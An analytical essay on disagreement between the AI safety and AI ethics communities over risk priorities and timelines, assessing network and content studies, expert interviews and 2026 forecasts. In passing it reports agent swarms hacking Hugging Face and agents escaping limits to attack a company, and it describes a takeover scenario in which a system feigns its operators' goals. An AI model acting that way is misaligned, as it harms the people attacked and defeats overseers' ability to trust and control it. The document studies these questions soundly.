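# Intellectual diversity and orthodoxy in AI safety: disagreement over risk priorities and timelines

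## What do people who work on AI risk disagree about?

Two research and policy communities study how artificial intelligence can harm people and what might prevent it. AI safety grew up around accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI, while AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Outsiders can easily take the two names for synonyms, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did until 2022, when he joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety and learned that the two groups "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks the remark is too pointed, though truer than he would like.

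### Where the two communities came from

AI ethics studies present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. A typical worry is that a court's program for scoring defendants will overrate black defendants' risk of offending again, and that judges will then keep people in prison who should have gone home. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, findings of racial bias in sentencing tools in 2016 gave the field much of its early energy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces its intellectual roots to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Researchers in the field met through the AI Now Institute and a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Timnit Gebru, one of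 the best known of them, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models.

AI safety starts from the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. If the system is more capable than people and its goal differs from theirs, they may not be able to stop it. That would be an existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Justen traces the community to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s, where the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. In 1998 he wanted humanity to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was writing about how to make such a system benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI,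 grew out of his blog and the list. Much of the money for AI safety has since come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. After 2022 the community grew beyond these circles. Senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined it, a public letter of 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and job loss and concentrated power became common worries alongside extinction.

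### Five disagreements under one quarrel

People who work on AI risk disagree about priorities, meaning which risks should get the most money, staff and attention, and about timelines, meaning when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching human professionals. People often argue as if priorities followed from timelines. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes an example of this mistake. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom had never assumed that it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

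One disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasts differ by decades and have shifted over time. Häggström cites a 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra whose median forecast was three decades away, and notes that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to under ten years. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how fast AI is accelerating AI research, and many people shortened their timelines again. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now treats an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 as his baseline. Zvi takes 2027 seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too much.

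Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because methods, applications and adoption each move at their own speed. Some of this gap comes from different definitions of when AI has arrived. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events could give dates twenty years apart if one means the year a system can first do a job and the other means the year most employers use it for that job.

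People also disagree about how likely catastrophe is, which is a separate question from when very capable systems will arrive. Häggström's case for existential risk has three premises. The first is that a machine could far exceed people in the skills needed to take over, the second is that developers can build one in the not-too-distant future, and the third is that it may put alien goals above human welfare unless developers take care to align it. Only the second premise concerns dates. A person can expect very capable systems by 2028 and still reject the third, or think that institutions will keep such systems under control. Bristow and colleagues regard disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable agents as arguably one of the root differences between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. AI safety people generally think such agents will be possible eventually, while AI ethics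 people put the chance in the foreseeable future near zero. Häggström complains that the critics rarely explain which step of the argument fails. He also says openly that he sympathizes with the AI safety side, so his account of the other side's reasoning deserves some caution.

People who agreed on every probability could still rank the risks differently because they weigh lives differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone name two moral questions that people cannot answer by forecasting: whether the living have a special claim on us over people who do not exist yet, and whether help should go first to whoever is worst off. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in AI safety's research agenda, under which everyone counts, including future generations. In AI ethics they find a concern for those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The timeline affects how much the weight given to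 future people matters. A catastrophe in 2090 would fall mostly on people not yet born, but one in 2030 would kill people now alive, so even someone who gives future generations no weight would have reason to fear it.

The communities also differ over what evidence is good enough to act on. An auditor can count the errors of a biased hiring tool, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, and AI ethics researchers object when others attach probabilities to such scenarios without data. Häggström replies that it would be reckless to treat the uncertainty as grounds for assuming that dangerous systems are decades off. Waiting for conclusive evidence of loss of control is risky because that evidence might be the loss itself. However, precautions can also do damage. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse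 if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather have governments reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb many kinds of shocks.

People who work on AI risk also disagree about which problems anyone can work on now. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he thought nobody could work on productively because nobody had set foot there. The comparison is weaker now that researchers have actual misbehaviour to study. In the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face. It is less clear whether researchers can fix such misbehaviour. Häggström found no convincing plan for alignment in 2024, and he links that lack to the growing feeling within AI safety that developers may need to slow down. Bristow and colleagues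 notice that AI ethics people believe developers can do something about the root problems, even though they see those problems as social and therefore hard. AI safety people doubt that developers will manage, even though they see the problems as technical, which ought to make them easier for developers.

People can combine these answers in many ways, as two invented examples show. Ruth expects AI to match human professionals by 2029. She audits software that decides welfare claims, because she puts the chance of losing control of AI well below 1%, thinks the needs of the poorest should come first, and has the skills for the work. Her short timeline makes the work more urgent, since she expects agencies to hand over many more decisions to software in the next three years. Anders expects the same level of AI around 2060. He works on detecting deception in AI systems, because he thinks loss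 of control is fairly likely once they are capable enough and that the basic research will take decades. Ruth would keep her job even if she adopted Anders's timeline, but she might change jobs if she heard a good argument that people are likely to lose control of AI.

### Capabilities and impacts

Much of the confusion comes from the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers used them for four things at once: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing a topic. The other two both concern time and can vary separately, so near-term or long-term capabilities can each have near-term or long-term impacts.

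| | Near impacts | Distant impacts |
|---|---|---|
| **Near capabilities** | A hiring tool turns away qualified women this year. | Today's data-hungry services change what people expect of privacy, and the change lasts for generations. |
| **Distant capabilities** | Builders demolish houses to make room for data centres, because companies expect much abler systems. | A system far abler than people takes control, and humanity never regains it. |

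The lower left cell is possible because the expectation of a system can hurt people before the system exists. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from November 2026, describes how the rush for computing power is crowding out housing in some places and has led to demolitions.

Prunkl and Whittlestone cared most about the upper right. They worked near there, on the medium- and long-term effects of fairly familiar AI, because a field that thinks in two camps tends to overlook this topic as too speculative for one camp and too ordinary for the other. They also insisted that both dimensions are matters of degree, which leaves room for questions about the next five or ten years.

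A classic concern of AI safety, agents that escape their limits and attack a company, counted as a long-term risk in 2020 and is now a present harm. Häggström wants to stop using "long-term" for an event that many experts think could come this decade. Bristow and colleagues object to "near-term" because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and the word can make people who work on them sound short-sighted.

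### Orthodoxy, diversity, neutrality

An orthodoxy is a set of views that most people in a community share and are penalized for rejecting. Suppose nine of ten researchers at an institute expect advanced AI within five years. That is a consensus, and it is an orthodoxy only if the tenth loses grants, invitations or a fair hearing for saying she disagrees. An opinion survey can't distinguish the two, because it measures agreement but not how dissenters are treated.

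Intellectual diversity is variety in the assumptions, methods and conclusions of the people working on a question. It differs from variety of background, but critics from AI ethics connect the two. They argue that AI safety draws its people from a narrow range of universities and social groups and therefore overlooks certain harms. An organisation is neutral on priorities if it refuses to say, or to imply by its conduct, that one class of risk matters more than another. Neutral conduct is harder than neutral statements because a budget can imply a ranking that no official statement contains.

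Diversity can also exist either within organisations or between them. If ten organisations each employ the same mixture of Ruths and Anderses, colleagues will argue in every office, but all ten organisations may settle on much the same compromise. If five employ only Ruths and five employ only Anderses, nobody argues at work, but the field pursues two quite different programmes. The argument that dissent improves decisions favours mixed organisations, because dissenters need to take part in the decisions. The argument for spreading bets requires organisations that act differently, and it may even count against mixing. Separation also risks fragmentation, in which groups no longer learn from one another or act together.

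### The camps in autumn 2026

By 2026 the division into two communities described only part of the public argument. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown. Later that month NPR produced a guide to the factions with six headings, which Texas Public Radio ran as *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

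Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" both want faster development and little regulation, and the tech right also wants American dominance over China. The populist right, whose most outspoken figure is Steve Bannon, fears for jobs, children and traditional values and distrusts the AI companies. "Safetyists" warn of catastrophe, effective altruists fund work to prevent it, and people in AI ethics focus on harms that are already happening. Others agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology, and they reject predictions of both utopia and doom.

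Some of these divisions are doubtful. NPR distinguishes effective altruists, as funders, from safetyists, as researchers and advocates, but it counts Yudkowsky, a researcher, among the effective altruists. Justen instead divides people by their view of Anthropic. Many around Yudkowsky consider the company hypocritical for building technology it considers dangerous, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as the cautious company that might set a standard for the others. Justen also denies that "normal technology" is a camp, since nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

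The number of camps also depends on the question used to sort people. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, also from September, sorts executives by whether they want to slow down or speed up and politicians by whether they want to regulate. This leaves out AI ethics researchers and puts Amodei and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, together on the side of restraint. Sanders appeared with Bannon at a Washington conference that month. Both called for government oversight and tight restrictions on AI, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. When such allies do back the same measure, they have an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that they support it for different reasons they haven't reconciled.

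Coalitions of this kind campaigned in the November midterm elections. Groups in favour of regulation outspent the industry's supporters by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew report that draws on Politico. It attributes their success to translating fears of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centres. Voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 completed counts on data-centre questions. The Center for AI Safety cautions that it is harder to tell how much the risks of AI itself influenced votes.

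People who work on AI safety were dividing over strategy. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities, and others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. By late November a new word, "Handoverism", had entered the dispute. It means building AI so powerful that people end up handing power over to it. Critics say this is Anthropic's plan. In *AI #196*, Zvi answers that the company has no plan, and Amodei has replied to the accusations at length.

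## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

Research papers are better evidence of how far apart researchers are than quarrels in the press, which a few outspoken people can keep going. Papers show who writes together and whose arguments they take up. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how the papers of each field treat the other in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (published in March, revised in October). Both papers describe a serious divide. Their data show two groups of researchers who mostly work apart, but some of the evidence for a rift is weaker than it looks.

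### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three specialise in the ethics or security of AI. They drew up 114 keywords for safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to discard every paper whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

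The researchers also used the keywords to assign each paper to a community. A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are pure safety (2,874 papers), those that score 0 are pure ethics (2,959), and those in between are mixed (609). The researchers labeled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together. For the network, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

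Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two authors from the same community. Roytburg and Miller found that it was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than the other two because it is a share of all links, while each community's figure is a share of only the links that include at least one of its authors. In every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the communities.

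- Overall, 47 + 36 = 83 of the 100 links stay inside a community, which is 83%.
- Safety authors take part in 47 + 17 = 64 links, and 47 of those 64 are with other safety authors, which is 73%.
- Ethics authors take part in 36 + 17 = 53 links, and 36 of those 53 are with other ethics authors, which is 68%.

The 17 cross-links count once in the overall figure, but they count against both communities in the separate figures.

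Some of this homophily would exist even if authors chose co-authors without regard to community. Each link has two ends, so 100 links have 200 ends. Safety authors hold 2 × 47 + 17 = 111 of them, or 55.5%, and ethics authors hold the other 44.5%. If the ends were paired at random, 0.555² = 31% of links would join two safety authors and 0.445² = 20% would join two ethics authors, giving a homophily of about 51%. The observed homophily is 83%, with only about a third as many cross-links as random pairing would produce.

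However, the method creates some of the gap, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Suppose Ruth, the welfare software auditor from the earlier example, writes a paper on loss of control with Anders, who studies deception in AI systems. The paper links them and moves both their scores towards safety. Co-authors will therefore tend to share a label even if they chose each other without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which almost never produced as much homophily. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a person's label and her papers, so the test can't show how much of the homophily comes from that connection. Large teams may distort the figure too, since a paper with ten authors creates 45 links and a paper with two creates only one.

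### The authors who work on both

The study's own count of authors is the biggest problem for the claim of a schism. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed. But the three kinds of link in the calculation above already add up to 100, which leaves no room for links involving mixed authors. The homophily figures are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left out those links or counted each mixed author under the closer community.

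The researchers describe the 83.1% of collaborations as being between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they probably included authors who had worked on both, sorting each into the closer community. If they had left these mixed authors out, there should have been no links between the communities. When a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, its keywords count toward both of their scores, so at least one of them becomes mixed. If the researchers did include mixed authors, many of the links within a community involve people who have worked on both subjects, and the 83.1% shows only that authors mostly write with people whose balance of topics resembles their own.

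The 51% also needs some caution, because an author can easily count as mixed. The safety keywords include "validation" and "interpretability", and the ethics keywords include "transparency". A fairness researcher who once described how she validated a model could count as mixed. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list matched 41.3% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list matched 56%. They therefore used the language model to remove irrelevant papers, but the labels of the remaining papers still depended on keywords.

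The share of researchers who know both subjects well is probably well below half. But only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, which suggests that many of the mixed authors have published separate safety and ethics papers. Such careers would be rare if the fields had split, so the data look more like two specialities with different centres and many researchers who publish in both.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

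Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a handful of brokers. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authorship links appear on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% appear on 88.1%.

The best-connected people in this network link almost everybody to almost everybody, and the division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points to their share of the paths between the two groups. When the researchers kept every link but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths between the two random groups.

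To test how fragile the connections were, the researchers removed the best-connected authors in steps. After they had removed 100, the share of paths running through the top 1% was zero, which they present as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1% of the 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so they had probably removed all of them by then. The share also falls to zero in the network with shuffled labels.

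The figures for the top 5% are more informative. The table gives them before and after 200 authors were removed, and for a third network in which the researchers rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

| Network | Paths through the top 5%, at the start | After removing 200 authors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 88.1% | 50.8% | 37 points |
| Labels shuffled | 86.4% | 47.5% | 39 points |
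| Links rewired | 77.0% | 18.3% | 59 points |

On these figures, the decline in the real network is slightly slower than in one of the random networks and much slower than in the other, although Roytburg and Miller write that it "far outpaces" the decline in the random ones.

Another part of the study better supports the importance of brokers. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so these authors account for more than their share of the cross-links. But this may be how research networks generally work. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that a small group of people with several affiliations held the field together, often people who had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The sample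 was small and hand-picked. Even so, if AI safety itself relies on a few connectors, it would be odd to treat the same reliance between AI safety and AI ethics as a symptom of their divide.

The last network measure is the share of researcher pairs that a chain of a given length can connect. Roytburg and Miller stress that after five steps only 16.9% of pairs across the divide between safety and ethics are connected, against 21.5% when they shuffle the labels, but their full results are less clear-cut.

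| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

After five steps, a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors. After seven steps, the difference between pairs from different communities and the average for pairs from the same community is small enough to be chance. Ethics researchers are hard to reach even from other parts of AI ethics, perhaps because they work in smaller teams or in more scattered disciplines.

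The expected figure of 21.5% is also too high. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the authors in the table should give roughly the average over all their pairs, which is about 19% if the two communities are as large as the groups of pure authors. The shuffle probably included mixed authors as well. They tend to have written more papers, which would make them easier to reach, so including them would exaggerate the shortfall.

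### How each field writes about the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, because people who write separately can still take each other's work seriously. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions and priorities, whether in a friendly or a hostile way. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together in one framework. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations, or modes.

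A paper about a chatbot that gives medical advice would be an example of disengagement if it measured whether women get worse answers than men and never discussed AI safety. It would be radical confrontation if it argued that fear of an AI takeover is a distraction from the patients whom chatbots mislead today. It would be compartmentalised coexistence if it explained that biased answers worry AI ethics researchers, that deceptive answers worry AI safety researchers and that the two problems are connected, but didn't go into what either group has argued. It would be critical bridging if it discussed where the two groups disagree about such chatbots and presented a test useful to both.

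| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The other 163 papers fall into three modes: 72 in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation. AI ethics papers are more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to confront the other field, though this difference is based on 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Some of these AI ethics papers argue that people who worry about loss of control credit AI systems with abilities that deployed systems often lack. AI safety papers are about twice as likely to put the concerns of both fields side by side, and nearly twice as likely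 to bridge them. Of these three differences, the one for bridging is the least certain.

Fewer than one in a hundred research papers in AI safety or AI ethics attacks the other field, although Aaronson heard that the two communities despised each other. 75% of AI ethics papers and 60% of AI safety papers never mention the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing and still count as disengaged.

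A language model scored the papers, using the full text wherever it was available. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, comprising the 172 that the model had initially placed in one of the rarer modes and 100 that it had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had seen the model's scores and reasons before revising their own.

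The rarer modes could also be more common than the model found. The researchers checked 100 of the more than 3,300 papers classified as disengaged. Even if they had found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 misclassified papers, which is large compared with the 163 papers in the rarer modes. Correcting those errors would only lower the share of disengaged papers from 95% to about 93%, so the main result would hold, but the comparisons between the fields might not.

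It is harder to say whether 95% is a lot, because nobody has run the same test on two neighbouring fields without a history of conflict. Papers on heart surgery rarely discuss the priorities of cancer researchers either. The definition of AI safety here is also broad. The collection includes papers from general AI laboratories on topics such as mislabelled data and robots that take too many risks when exploring, which gave researchers no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that draws on social science, for the practical reason that it is still unclear what the label covers. This excluded some of the work most likely to connect the two fields.

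### The problems both fields study

AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on many of the same problems but ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks that each field discusses into detailed categories and picked out seven that appear in both. The questions in the table illustrate how the fields differ in emphasis.

| Shared problem | A question from AI ethics | A question from AI safety |
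|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can interpret | Can a woman whose loan application fails get an explanation that she can act on? | Which mechanisms inside the model produce its behaviour, and can people monitor them? |
| Badly specified systems | Where do people and systems misunderstand each other in real use? | Has the system learned the goal that its designers meant? |
| Unreliable tests and benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair results? | Do the tests reveal dangerous abilities? |
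| Weak governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | Is the system reliable from development to retirement? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did the developer use abusive or copyrighted material? | What has the model memorised? |
| Data that changes after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system still work? |
| Malicious use | Will a robot obey an immoral command? | Can a user talk the model out of its safeguards? |

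The two fields also share methods. Both try to work out what people value and train systems accordingly, for example by having people rate a model's answers. Both look for ways to audit systems, protect private data and explain a system's decisions after it has made them. Their papers have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because AI safety papers have moved closer to the average AI ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this convergence may only reflect researchers' use of AI tools to polish their prose.

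Many topics are still discussed almost entirely in one field's papers. AI ethics papers cover facial recognition, algorithmic management at work and people's ability to appeal against automated decisions, while AI safety papers cover catastrophe, AI systems that improve themselves and hidden "backdoors" that attackers plant in models.

Most contact between the two fields is about values rather than shared technical problems. Of the 91 papers in the confrontation and bridging modes, roughly a third deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with how systems learn what people want. Each topic appears in only about a tenth of the disengaged papers. Some authors use a method from AI safety to ask whose values a system should follow, and others deny that conflicting values can be reduced to one training target. Protection against attacks and unusual inputs appears in a fifth of the disengaged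 papers but in none of the 91.

Authors who engage with the other side agree with it more than one would expect from the public argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position that each of the 163 papers took on every risk and remedy it discussed at length. Of 1,254 recorded positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions and just over 1% contested it. No human coder checked these records independently. The papers were also selected because they engage with both sides, so they are weak evidence of what authors who never mention the other side think.

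### Contact outside papers, and the cost of separation

*What holds AI safety together?* uses co-authorship rather than citations partly because co-authorship is a public commitment, whereas a citation may be praise, criticism or courtesy. But co-authorship misses most of the ordinary ways in which researchers influence one another. Two researchers could have lunch together every day and comment on each other's drafts without being linked in the network. A link may also connect people who have never spoken, such as two of the thirty authors on a large paper.

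Much AI safety work also appears outside journals and conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded company reports and preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have missed changes on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. The separation could be greater there if people write mainly for readers who share their assumptions, or smaller if they argue with outsiders more freely than they would in a paper. Neither study covers how companies, funders and government offices decide which risks get money and staff.

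Roytburg and Miller think the separation does harm, and they use their results to argue for joint conferences and shared tests. They say each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture. Their examples are the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which they think largely neglects bias, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which doesn't deal with long-term catastrophic risks. But the two documents had different purposes, and the network data don't show that more co-authorship would have changed either one. Measuring any harm would require comparing outcomes, for instance by checking whether teams with members from both fields overlook fewer faults in the systems they test.

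The most plausible harm comes from a safeguard that solves one field's problem and worsens the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in AI models can bias them against marginalised groups. An engineer who tests only for toxicity would miss that bias. They also cite a proof that making a system both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. They want researchers to study systematically how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict. This would require the fields to cooperate on technical robustness, the subject on which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted no bridging papers.

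They write that some disagreements come from values a healthy field should preserve, and that trying to bridge them could produce a false consensus. They also accept that confrontation or disengagement may sometimes be more useful than bridging, especially where a compromise would weaken AI regulation, but they did not test when this is the case.

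## Does AI safety have an orthodoxy on timelines and the main risk?

An orthodoxy requires both a widely shared view and a penalty for rejecting it. Lists of co-authors show whom researchers work with, but not what they believe or what happens when they disagree. Interviews and forecasts can reveal the shared view, but the penalty is harder to study because people who expect one may keep quiet or never join the field.

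### What seventeen experts believed

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked when they expected human-level AI, defined as a system that can do practically all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. McLean also asked how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the field might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made.

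The sample is biased both towards and against finding disagreement. McLean looked for a variety of opinions, which makes the field seem more divided than it is. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, so the traditional view probably lost some of its firmest supporters. But everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews could not measure how many people in the field reject it. One interviewee, Adam Gleave, founded FAR.AI, which published the results.

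The table lists the points on which McLean counted people on both sides. The numbers are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview.

| Question | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | Yes, with some changes: 7 | No, it will be quite different: 4 |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | Likely: 4 | Unlikely: 1 |
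| Could a misaligned AI system take over? | Accepted the story to some degree: 7 | Disputed it: 2 |
| Is regulation a promising way to prevent disaster? | Yes: 7 | Not enthusiastic: 2 |
| Is studying the mechanisms inside AI models among the best research? | Yes: 6 | No: 2 |

The takeover story was the most common account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In some versions, the system pretends to share its operators' goals so that they leave it alone. Alex Turner disputed the story, arguing that language models usually do what a user has in mind, even when the request is short and vague. He thought an AI takeover could happen, but only if a person asked for it.

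Others worried more about social and economic harms. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%. People can earn a living today because their labour has value, and she feared that AI would take that value away. Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which AI systems work in banks and courts but don't reliably follow social and legal rules. People would stop trusting these institutions, and the economy might never recover.

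These differences affect what people want done. Belrose supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, to keep a small elite from controlling the technology. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat. Three people wanted to slow AI development, yet three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

The experts also criticised their own field. Nine said it had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work because researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Eight called the field too insular, and two of them said it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. Concern about safety had helped bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five experts thought the existence of these companies was probably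 bad.

Many of these critics spoke under their own names, which is some evidence that dissent on such matters is not very risky. However, McLean chose people partly for their seniority. A well-known researcher can call the field's founding arguments weak and keep their job, while a student hoping for a first grant may be more careful.

### Forecasts of different events

The best-known short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research during 2027 and then lose control of the resulting systems. By early 2026 the group had moved its forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk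 management expert, said that many others had also lengthened their timelines as they noticed how uneven AI systems' abilities were.

Timelines then shortened. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also explained some weaknesses of their earlier method, which extrapolated METR's "time horizon", a measure of the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It is unclear which time horizon, if any, would be enough for a company to do without its engineers, and people disagree strongly about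 whether the trend will steepen.

The method they now prefer starts from how much AI speeds up engineers. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every six months. They would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The forecaster continues the series until the gain reaches the size expected from full automation. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time and the size of that final gain.

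In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. All six forecasters now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the six, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published the update quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

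The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gets much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a broader panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

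FRI asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming that it did, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Both that date and 2050 are later than any the AI Futures Project forecasts, but FRI collected its answers in April and May, before METR's November estimate.

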